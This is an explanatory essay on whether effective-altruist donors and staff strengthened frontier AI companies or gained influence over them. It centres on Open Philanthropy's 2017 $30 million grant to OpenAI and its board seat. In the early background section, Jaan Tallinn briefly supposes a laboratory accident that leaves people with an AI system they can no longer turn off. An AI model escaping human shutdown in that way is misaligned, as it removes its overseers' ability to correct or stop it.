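# Effective-altruist money and staff in frontier AI companies: did they strengthen the firms or buy influence over them?

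## The movement, its donors and the companies

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its adherents first became known for giving to the world's poorest people through charities with strong evidence behind them. Some of them also came to think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. People from this part of the movement then gave money to OpenAI, bought early shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, and went to work at all three. These are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models.

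Hardly anyone disputes that the ties exist, and the donors have publicly acknowledged most of them. People disagree about whether the money and staff made the companies richer, more capable or more legitimate than they would otherwise have been, or pushed them towards safety. They also disagree about how much of either effect would have happened anyway.

### How the movement came to worry about AI

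Effective altruists draw on the utilitarian ethics of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, among others, and the movement has found its supporters mainly at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, according to Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free...* (2025). Many would argue for funding malaria prevention over a local food bank in the United States, because the same sum saves more lives. The movement's largest funder chooses between causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), lead poisoning did well on all counts because it accounts for around a million deaths a year, similar to malaria's toll, yet drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh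 fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric. The method favours problems that other donors overlook, which in 2015 included the safety of AI.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists believe that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be an enormous number of them. If the future could hold a trillion people, an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save, on average, a million future lives, which is more than almost any charity can claim. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure the one-in-a-million reduction. Coefficient Giving concedes a similar point. It finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful when the goal is to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, and relies more on qualitative judgement. Many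 effective altruists do not put longtermist causes first, and the community constantly argues about its priorities.

Worry about AI does not depend on longtermism either, because anyone who expects very powerful systems within a decade or two has reason enough to worry for people alive today. The argument that did most to persuade the early donors is about a machine that improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, came across the idea in the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a talk at one of the movement's conferences, he explained that he pictured a laboratory accident that leaves people with a system they can no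 longer turn off.

By then Tallinn also gave weight to a slower and messier possibility, in which systems reach or pass human ability without understanding their own workings. No sudden leap would follow, but the world would still become unstable because humans would no longer be its smartest planners. He argued that such systems could be dangerous without malice, because people survive only within a narrow band of temperatures and a system with other aims has no reason to keep the planet inside it. He treated this as an argument about what could happen, and assigned "some probability mass" to each story he could not find a fault in.

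The couple who became the movement's largest funders took longer to worry about AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had invested in an AI company in 2012 and thought the danger was science fiction. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* he recalled assuming that developers would keep such systems off the internet and switch them off if anything went wrong. Instead, developers connected them at once and showed them without controls because that made the best demonstration. He had also predicted that language models of the GPT-2 era (2019) would never scale, and found he had been wrong when he checked his old statements. His wife, Cari Tuna, said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for years she "didn't fully feel the urgency". She changed her mind because she watched the technology advance and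 trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

These donors added an economic reason to the technical ones. A company that makes its AI more powerful collects the reward quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people, so competing companies will spend too little on safety. Coefficient Giving calls this a classic case for philanthropy. It is a good argument for paying researchers outside the companies, but much less clearly one for giving money to a company, because the same competitive pressure affects how the company uses the money. Some research both makes AI systems more powerful (capabilities research) and makes them more reliable and controllable (safety research). Moskovitz thinks even research into how models work internally does both, and said he did not "feel super resolved" about the tension.

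The worry has since spread well beyond the people who first raised it. In 2018 Tallinn complained that the strangest thing one could say about AI in respectable company was that it might cause unemployment. Eight years later Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that people could lose control of AI, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

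### The donors

Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook and then co-founded Asana, which sells software for managing work. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away the vast majority of their wealth. They write in their founders' letter, *Our Story*, that it has distributed more than $5 billion.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple built a research and grantmaking team with GiveWell, an organisation that assesses charities and whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had impressed them early on. The team took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so its grants in the 2010s were made under the old name. It is a limited liability company with several nonprofit affiliates, an unusual form for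 a grantmaker.

The reason for the name change bears on who held the influence. The organisation's communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many outsiders treated the two as one. It changed its name because it wanted to attract other donors, who gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. But when Open Philanthropy made its early decisions about AI, it was almost entirely spending one couple's money. By late 2025 it had put more than $580 million into AI safety, about a seventh of the more than $4 billion it had given in all, with the largest share going to global health.

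Tallinn, an Estonian, was a founding engineer of Skype and used the money from its sale in 2009 to invest in technology companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he has invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. He was also on DeepMind's board for a time. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to human survival.

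Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly the movement's second major source of money, around 2022. FTX also bought shares in Anthropic. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Of these four, only Bankman-Fried plainly adopted the movement's label. A speaker in *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, a podcast extract, calls him an effective altruist and "a strong proponent of risk-neutrality", which means judging a gamble by its average outcome, however bad the worst one is. Tallinn is a less clear case. The organisers of the 2018 talk introduced him as a longtime effective altruist, and he spoke there as a friend of the movement. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described him as one of its most prominent backers and reported that he was questioning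 whether anyone should run companies on its principles.

Moskovitz and Tuna keep more distance from the movement. Their founders' letter sets out the same method, including the search for important and neglected problems, without using the words "effective altruism", and Tuna told the Associated Press that most of the organisation's funding partners are outside the community. Journalists have been less careful to separate the couple from the movement. *Giving away a Facebook fortune*, an early press profile that Good Ventures keeps on its website, describes them as organising the foundation to adopt the movement's principles, and Puck calls them its "patron saints". Moskovitz told Stratechery that he had begun donating "near" the community, and he generally refers to effective altruists as "they". Yet on the movement's online forum he has discussed at length the damage his grants did to its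 reputation and his discomfort with Good Ventures being the sole funder of some causes.

Moskovitz's reasons for keeping his distance go beyond public relations. He argues that there is no central organisation and that effective altruists disagree with one another: some want to pause AI development, and he does not. His foundation gives particular groups money for particular work. His interviewer, Ben Thompson, replied that a donor who gives them millions is "sort of enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz is right that a grant to one group doesn't prove a common plan, but Thompson's point still holds, because people who do not coordinate can depend on the same few donors. It therefore makes sense to speak of movement-linked donors, meaning funders or investors with documented ties to effective altruism or to the existential-risk community around it, whether or not they accept the label.

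Some of the companies' founders are equally wary of the term "effective altruism". The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic founder who is married to Karnofsky, calling it "a bit of an outdated term" and saying she does not identify with it.

### The companies and their legal forms

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, because training large models needed more money than donations could supply. It converted that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. After the conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about a quarter of the shares and had the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

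Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 as an ordinary private company with investors. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with its own AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. It has no outside shareholders of its own, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has final authority over it.

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other researchers left OpenAI, worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its chatbot, Claude, competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

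An organization's legal form determines what its donors or investors get in return for their money. A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn income and pay good salaries, but nobody can take the surplus as profit, and its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. Donors receive no shares, and they have no say in its decisions unless they bargain for one. Investors in an ordinary company own it, share in its gains and normally elect its directors.

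A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty protects directors who turn down a profitable course for the sake of the purpose, but does much less to compel them to do so. In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's corporation are registered, the law does not fix how much weight the purpose must carry. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty, so the public it is meant to serve cannot. Tallinn said in 2018 that anyone who optimises for two targets will not be great at either, and that he therefore supported almost entirely nonprofits. He later bought shares in Anthropic.

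Most of the formal power in all these structures lies with the board of directors. A board seat is a control right, meaning a formal power over a company. It gives a director access to information that outsiders never see and a vote on the most important decisions, such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive, raising capital or selling the company. One vote among several decides little without allies, and a director owes loyalty to the organisation and its purpose even when a donor's money secured the seat. A board observer may attend meetings and usually speak, but has no vote. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he was a board observer at Anthropic.

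Shares do not always carry votes, and a company can give the right to elect directors to someone other than the shareholders. Anthropic did this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. That arrangement now has to work with public shareholders, since Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Altman has postponed OpenAI's listing, probably until 2027.

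## The argument that the ties reinforce corporate power

### The systemic change objection

Philosophers had accused effective altruism of accommodating the powerful even before OpenAI existed. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), Amia Srinivasan reviewed *Doing Good Better*, a guide to effective altruism by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement. She complained that he ignores why the world's poorest people are poor. MacAskill compares charities largely by the years of healthy life that each pound buys, and he takes as given the debt, war and exploitation that produce the misery. Effective altruism, she wrote, "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". She did not deny that his advice saves lives, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to one of the charities he endorses.

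This is the systemic change objection, which philosophers also call the institutional critique. Critics say effective altruists treat harms one by one and so leave in place, or even strengthen, the institutions that cause them.

Srinivasan also argued that the arithmetic behind longtermism can produce the conclusions donors want. That summer the movement had held a conference at Google's headquarters, where threats to human survival dominated much of the programme and the favoured remedy was more money for AI research. "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" she asked. A flattering conclusion can still be true, but its appeal is a good reason to check the calculations carefully. On the movement's forum, the opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* praised the review's thoughtfulness and urged readers to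 learn from it.

The philosopher Alice Crary pressed the objection harder in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She argued that the movement's methods favour whatever is easiest to measure, usually a single action with quick results, over long campaigns to change institutions. Critics call this measurability bias. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on the movement's principles. In 2019 it gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, while the other two aimed at more structural change. Crary accepts that better conditions spare many animals pain and might hasten the end of factory farming, but she argues that they might also help it last, because the reformers leave the meat companies' underlying business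 alone.

A donor who pays for safety research inside an AI company is in much the same position as a charity that wins better conditions from a meat company. The work may do good, and it may also make the company easier to accept. Crary leaves open which effect is larger in farming, and her argument does not show which is larger in AI.

A better tally of effects would not satisfy her, though. She holds that people can see what is unjust about a social arrangement only if they know its history and attend to those who suffer under it. So she thinks a movement that insists on judging everything from an impartial standpoint has cut itself off from that knowledge, and new measurements won't restore it.

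Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, makes the same criticism of longtermism and its rich backers, among whom she names Moskovitz and Tallinn. She argues that longtermism succeeded because it suits the economic system that made its donors rich, treating that system as off limits to criticism and letting the donors think of themselves as world saviours. She also objects to large private foundations in general, because they shape public life with little accountability and their tax exemptions use up money that voters could have directed. She treats the fraud at FTX as secondary, since the corruption that concerns her is legal.

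Crary infers a lot from the fit between the ideas and the donors' interests. The fit is real, but it doesn't show that the donors chose the ideas because of it. Moskovitz, for example, at first dismissed the danger, which would be odd if he had been looking for a flattering cause.

### Berkey's reply

The most careful reply is *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017) by Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania. He takes effective altruists to be committed to using the available evidence to find out what would best promote the values that matter. If a critic shows that political reform would do more good than malaria nets, she has corrected their estimates but not challenged their principles, and they have every reason to pay for reform. She does reject their principles if she says that people should work for reform even when it has almost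 no chance of success and the nets would certainly save lives. Berkey finds that position implausible because it implies that our reasons to join an effort don't weaken as its chances of success fall.

He adds that reforming global institutions takes a long time, so it would mostly help people other than those who are poor today. Respect for today's poor therefore cannot require anyone to put reform ahead of helping them now. Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed him about the article, illustrated the point with a battlefield doctor, who should surely treat the wounded soldier and not just protest against the war.

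Berkey also argued that effective altruists should be open to ambitious political reform, because they already fund work on extinction risks, where any one project will probably achieve nothing but success would be very valuable. He sees no principled reason for critics to favour long shots at reform over long shots at preventing extinction. Srinivasan had already conceded that nothing in the movement's principles stops it from backing an anti-capitalist revolution, but she doubted that anyone could quantify the value of one.

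I think Berkey wins the argument about principles.

Berkey says less about practice, and he admits that the movement's public outreach tends to give a narrower impression of what it would support. Crary grants that his kind of reply is "to some extent valid". Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* shifts the criticism from the movement's core principles to its research methods, where Berkey's dilemma applies less. The dispute over AI companies is also about practice, because a donor with sound principles can still misjudge what money does inside a company. The comparison with a battlefield doctor also fits these donors poorly, because such a doctor doesn't usually give the army money and recruits, as critics say the donors did for the companies.

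### How critics apply it to AI companies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly on Google's AI ethics team, made this argument in Wired within weeks of FTX's collapse. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda of the whole AI field and had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She also objected that AI investors fund safety research, and that their financial interests shape it at the expense of the marginalised people whom existing systems already harm.

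Gebru holds the effective-altruist movement responsible for an AI race, which is a larger claim than that its donors helped OpenAI or Anthropic grow. Companies also race for profit, so the existence of a race is not enough to establish that the movement started it. Supporting her claim requires evidence that particular companies began sooner or moved faster because of the movement's money or people. Some critics offer evidence of this kind when they say that safety staff sped up AI development.

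According to Crary, Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, stressed that if the survival of trillions of future people is at stake, almost any means can seem justified, including steps that kill millions now. The same reasoning could excuse a company for building technology its founders consider dangerous, if they believe humanity's future is safer in their hands. This is a warning about what people might justify, and most longtermists reject violent conclusions.

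Torres and Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their 2024 paper of that name traces the movements to shared roots in eugenics and argues that they use artificial general intelligence as a vehicle for utopian promises. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres explained that the acronym saved them from listing every connection person by person. One such connection was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The shared offices are good evidence of a common social circle, but little evidence of whether it made any AI company stronger.

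Gebru has some sympathisers inside the movement. A member suggested in the forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* that she and her colleagues should be natural allies, and took her removal from Google as a sign of the trouble that comes when a few firms hold unaccountable technological power. Other insiders say more bluntly that the movement will never seriously oppose the groups it depends on, because it takes its money from technology billionaires, recruits at elite universities and prizes good relations with AI companies. Some members accept that description and defend the policy, arguing that everyone would otherwise ignore them.

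### The argument step by step

These critics differ in tone and politics, but when they talk about AI companies their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Movement-linked donors and staff supplied the companies with money, talent and legitimacy.
2. Without them, the companies would have had less of all this.
3. The companies' power grew.
4. The donors and staff did not gain enough control over the companies to offset that growth.

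The argument's conclusion, the reinforcement claim, is that the ties made the companies richer, more capable or more legitimate than they would otherwise have been, and that nothing the donors got in return made up for it. Defenders usually answer with the influence claim, that the ties changed what the companies did in the direction the donors or staff wanted, but both claims could be true.

Records can show who supplied money and talent, and nobody doubts that the companies have become more powerful. Whether they would have less power without the ties is also a factual question, but a much harder one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a donor had kept the money. The difference between what happened and what would have happened is the counterfactual effect. It determines how much of the growth in premise 3 to blame on the ties, since a company can become enormously powerful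 for reasons unrelated to an early donor.

The premise about control mixes fact and judgement. Anyone can count board seats and check how the directors voted, but judging that the control was not "enough" requires weighing the harm of a stronger company against the good of a restrained one. The argument also depends on an unstated moral premise that the growth of these companies was bad. Someone who would rather have a cautious company at the frontier than leave the field to careless ones could accept every factual premise and still approve of the ties.

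Crary would object to counting influence over a company as an offset. If a billionaire's foundation gains that influence, power has passed from one unaccountable body to another, and the public has gained nothing. Srinivasan's objection doesn't depend on evidence about outcomes. She thinks it is wrong to make money from exploitation even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because it matters what a person does with her own life. People who agree with her may refuse a job at an AI company or a share in its profits, whatever the company would have done without them.

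### Displacement

Money is the easiest contribution to estimate. Displacement is the case in which a donor's money replaces money the company would have raised from someone else. If a donor invests I, and a share d of it replaces other money, then:

net addition = (1 − d) × I

If a donor invests $100 million in a company and other investors would have supplied none of it, d is 0 and the donor added the full $100 million. If others would have supplied $90 million, d is 0.9 and the donor added $10 million. If they would have supplied all of it, d is 1 and the company has the same amount of money it would have had anyway.

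MacAskill once assumed something close to d = 1 for careers. He argued that if you turn down a job in banking, someone else will take it and do the same harm, so you may as well take it and give away the salary. In an academic paper he compared such a banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he had set up, had backed away from this argument. There was good economic reason to think that an extra applicant increases the total number of bankers rather than just changing who does the banking. The same may be true of investors and AI researchers, so the fact that a company had other offers does not show that d is 1.

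The answer also depends on whether the decision is one donor's or the whole group's. Suppose ten donors each put in $10 million. If any one of them drops out, other investors replace $9 million, so each donor, taken alone, added only $1 million. If all ten stay away, the company might find only $40 million elsewhere, so the group added $60 million, six times the sum of the separate figures. The philosopher Alexander Dietz argued that the best version of the institutional critique concerns such collective obligations, which he thinks effective altruists neglect. Berkey replied in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019) that this is not what the other critics meant. He had also argued in 2017 that what one person should do depends partly on what others can be expected to do. That reasoning suits a lone donor, but a movement whose members share advisers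 and conferences can hardly treat each contribution as an isolated decision.

High displacement helps the defenders less than it seems to. If a donor's money mostly replaced money that other investors would have provided, the donor hardly strengthened the company and may even have kept out a more profit-minded shareholder. But a company that can easily replace a donor's money has little reason to give the donor any control in exchange for it. The displaced investors also still have their money and may put it into a rival AI company, in which case the industry grows by more than the formula shows.

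The formula leaves out legitimacy and recruitment because they don't come in dollars that another investor could match. When people known for worrying about catastrophe back a company, they signal to researchers, officials and journalists that it takes the danger seriously. An ordinary venture fund could replace the money but not the signal. A small grant may send that signal as clearly as a large one, so the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its effect. A researcher who would never have joined a purely commercial laboratory might join one that her friends in the movement trust, and her work then adds to what the company can do. Critics also say that such a reputation helps leading firms obtain safety rules that shield them from competitors. The association can also become a liability, and the movement's approval carried much less weight after FTX collapsed.

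### Four questions for each tie

Critics and defenders often point to the same tie. A critic can cite Moskovitz's observer seat at Anthropic as proof that the movement was bound up with the company, while a defender can cite it as proof that someone worried about safety was in the room. It proves that he had access. It doesn't show that he changed a decision, or that the company was any stronger for having him there. The same goes for shared offices, a conference at Google's headquarters or a former colleague on the staff. To get from access to effect, in either direction, one has to ask of each tie:

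1. What did the company get, in money, talent, legitimacy or time?
2. What did the donor or employee get, in information, votes, formal powers or financial return?
3. What would probably have happened without the tie?
4. Did the influence hold when it conflicted with something the company badly wanted?

Influence is hard to detect when a company and its donors want the same thing. A company that publishes safety research that also improves its products may have done so to please a donor, or may have wanted to anyway. The two explanations can be told apart only when safety requires a sacrifice from the company, such as delaying a product, losing an investor or removing its chief executive.

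## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It also stated what it expected in return. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

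The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on anything. Most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy expected such support to do some good in itself, but it wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to help shape how OpenAI handled safety and governance. By Open Philanthropy's own reasoning, the grant would have failed if the money helped OpenAI flourish but the partnership changed nothing.

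### Why the donor wanted to be close to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the broader proposal. It wanted to work closely with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The organisation also had to be advancing the technology and employ top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious, a smaller AI company, may also have fitted, but it published too little about its research for outsiders to tell.

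Open Philanthropy thought companies like these would largely determine whether people could do good safety research, whether other scientists took the subject seriously, and how governments thought about AI if powerful systems were close. It thought that if such systems arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field. It preferred being able to react to events over betting on one line of research, and it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

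If OpenAI was going to be important, a seat on its board would be more valuable, but a donor could also do more harm by speeding up its work. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy set out the benefits at length but never weighed the possibility that $30 million might bring dangerous AI sooner. It may have considered this privately, since it wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant.

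Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), for close analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research, which could just as easily make systems more powerful as make them safer. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

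Neither side seems to have expected a conflict. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed distributing AI widely, and Open Philanthropy had worried that this could backfire if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining clear disagreement, though it expected that some might arise. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". The terms it announced fit that confidence. They gave Karnofsky a board seat and a shared oversight role, but included no veto and no right to hold back a later instalment.

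### The people on both sides

At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

Two of the grantmaker's technical advisers were paid by OpenAI when it was considering the grant. This mattered because it based its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organisations "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and also consulted its technical advisers about the grant itself. It did not say which advisers held which views, and it also talked to other AI laboratories and safety groups.

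The friendships that gave Open Philanthropy weekly access to OpenAI also made it harder for the funder to judge OpenAI coldly. A defender could plausibly answer that any well-informed adviser would probably have had some conflict, because in 2017 very few people both understood the research and worried about its dangers, and most of them knew one another. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing the details, down to the living arrangements, but disclosure warns readers about a conflict without removing it.

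### How much money it was

The $30 million grant was a little over a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised, and about a third of what donors other than Elon Musk gave. OpenAI (2024) disclosed, during its legal fight with Musk, that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion commitment announced at OpenAI's launch, but most of that money never arrived.

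According to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, OpenAI took in $33.2 million in donations in 2017 and spent $28.7 million, or about $2.4 million a month. At that rate the whole grant would have covered twelve and a half months. But OpenAI's spending nearly doubled the next year, so a $10 million instalment would have covered a little over four months at the 2017 rate or a little over two months at the 2018 rate. The comparison is not useful after 2018, because OpenAI moved most of its work into the new for-profit arm and the nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019.

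| Compared with | Amount | Share the grant made up |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment announced at OpenAI's launch | $1 billion | 3% (whole grant) |
| All donations to the nonprofit | about $135 million | 22% (whole grant) |
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% (one instalment) |
| OpenAI's spending in 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% (one instalment) |

These figures assume that Open Philanthropy paid on the announced schedule. The jump in spending came from non-salary costs, which rose from about $14 million in 2017 to $38 million in 2018, while salaries fell slightly. Computing power is the most likely explanation, but the returns do not itemise these costs in enough detail to confirm it.

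The OpenAI grant was also eight times as large as the one Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky that worked only on AI risk. MIRI was to receive $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), this was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies that MIRI ran on roughly $2.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

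The gap doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy valued OpenAI's safety work eight times as highly as MIRI's, because MIRI could hardly have used $30 million and Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about its research. Its reasons for granting MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 are more telling. Besides doubting the research, Open Philanthropy had felt that "a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". By late 2017 it worried less about this, because it had made several other grants in the field. But it had published no such caution about OpenAI, which got sixty times as much as MIRI's 2016 grant.

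### Hoffman's critique

The best-known criticism at the time centred on endorsement. The donor had got a board seat for about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment, which some people considered a bargain. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, also posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, the blogger Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the problem. He reasoned that if OpenAI had not asked for an amount of money that mattered to it, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the donor's public backing for its claim to be a safety venture.

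Readers disputed this in the comments. One said OpenAI didn't need Open Philanthropy's endorsement because it had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Another knew of nobody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about someone deciding a year later where to put money or effort. That person, he said, would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, hear little criticism from the other organisations it funded, and take this for a consensus.

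Another reader made a better objection, which the later figures support. She wrote that OpenAI's billion dollars was pledged, not yet in hand, so $30 million might be a large part of the money it could actually use. Hoffman accepted that this was plausible, but thought it left Open Philanthropy no better off. If the grant helped OpenAI grow, the donor had enlarged an organisation whose work, in his view, increased the risk from AI, and if it did not, the donor had given up some of its reputation instead.

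Hoffman's original inference fails because OpenAI did need the money, which is an ordinary reason to accept a grant. But a grant can supply both cash and credibility. A commenter on the forum post *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* later described going through roughly the process Hoffman had predicted. The commenter was shocked by the grant at first, then decided that a board seat was worth a lot and that $30 million would not speed OpenAI up much, and felt still better on learning that Christiano and other trusted people had gone to work there. One person's memory can't show how many others reasoned the same way or acted on it, but it does show that the grant reassured at least one worried person, which a cheque from an ordinary investor would not have done.

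### What would have happened without it

Some years later, a member asked on the movement's forum what the donor had done with its board seat. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant, replied himself after going back to messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky. He gave "effectively 0% of the probability mass" to the idea that OpenAI would not have got started without the grant. That is hard to dispute, because OpenAI had already been running for more than a year. He thought that without the grant it would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought its first funders might have given more instead.

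Another participant objected that most critics imagined an OpenAI that had less money or had to accept worse terms, and so moved more slowly, rather than a world without OpenAI. Giving up a board seat seemed a real concession, which suggested to the participant that OpenAI had no easy alternatives. Moskovitz replied that it was a small concession, because young companies normally give seats to their main backers, and that Sam Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation than a sale. Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to the acceleration.

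Altman's memory of a friendly invitation does not quite match the published account, in which OpenAI asked for safety funding and the donor responded with a larger proposal. Both accounts could be true if Altman was happy to accept, but the donor seems to have pushed more than the word "invitation" suggests.

The most interesting challenge concerned luck. A participant argued that companies applying known methods can raise money fairly predictably, but research that pushes the limits of AI is messy. The participant imagined an urn in which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a model impressive enough to attract large investors. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a laboratory with no other money, $30 million would buy a 26% chance. For one that already had $105 million, about what OpenAI raised from everybody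 else, the extra 30 draws would raise the chance from 65% to 74%. The participant agreed that the gain shrinks as other funding grows, and the urn's cost and odds are invented, but nine percentage points would still be a lot if winning meant a lead in AI.

The writer of the reply, apparently Moskovitz again, argued that success is not all or nothing. After an expensive experiment fails, a laboratory needs to raise perhaps $30 million, not a billion, at whatever valuation investors will accept, to get to the next result. The writer had watched many funding rounds as a board member of Vicarious, which was purely a research laboratory for most of its life. Investors there had needed an exciting story and some smaller milestones, but not a breakthrough. OpenAI could also, in theory, have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced.

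Later events have weakened that last point. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk had been making quarterly donations and paying the rent on an office building. He suspended the donations in 2017. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said that this had left it with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half. The Verge lists both Good Ventures and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, among OpenAI's major donors, so movement-linked donations to OpenAI totaled more than the grant alone.

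Altman had a motive in court to stress how much Musk's withdrawal hurt OpenAI, but the tax returns support him. According to ProPublica, OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million, about three months' spending. Without a $10 million instalment of the grant, and with nothing to replace it, OpenAI would have ended the year nearly $3 million in the red. By the end of 2018, with two instalments gone, the shortfall would have been about $18 million. OpenAI would have had to cut its research or find the money elsewhere, and it was already struggling to raise enough.

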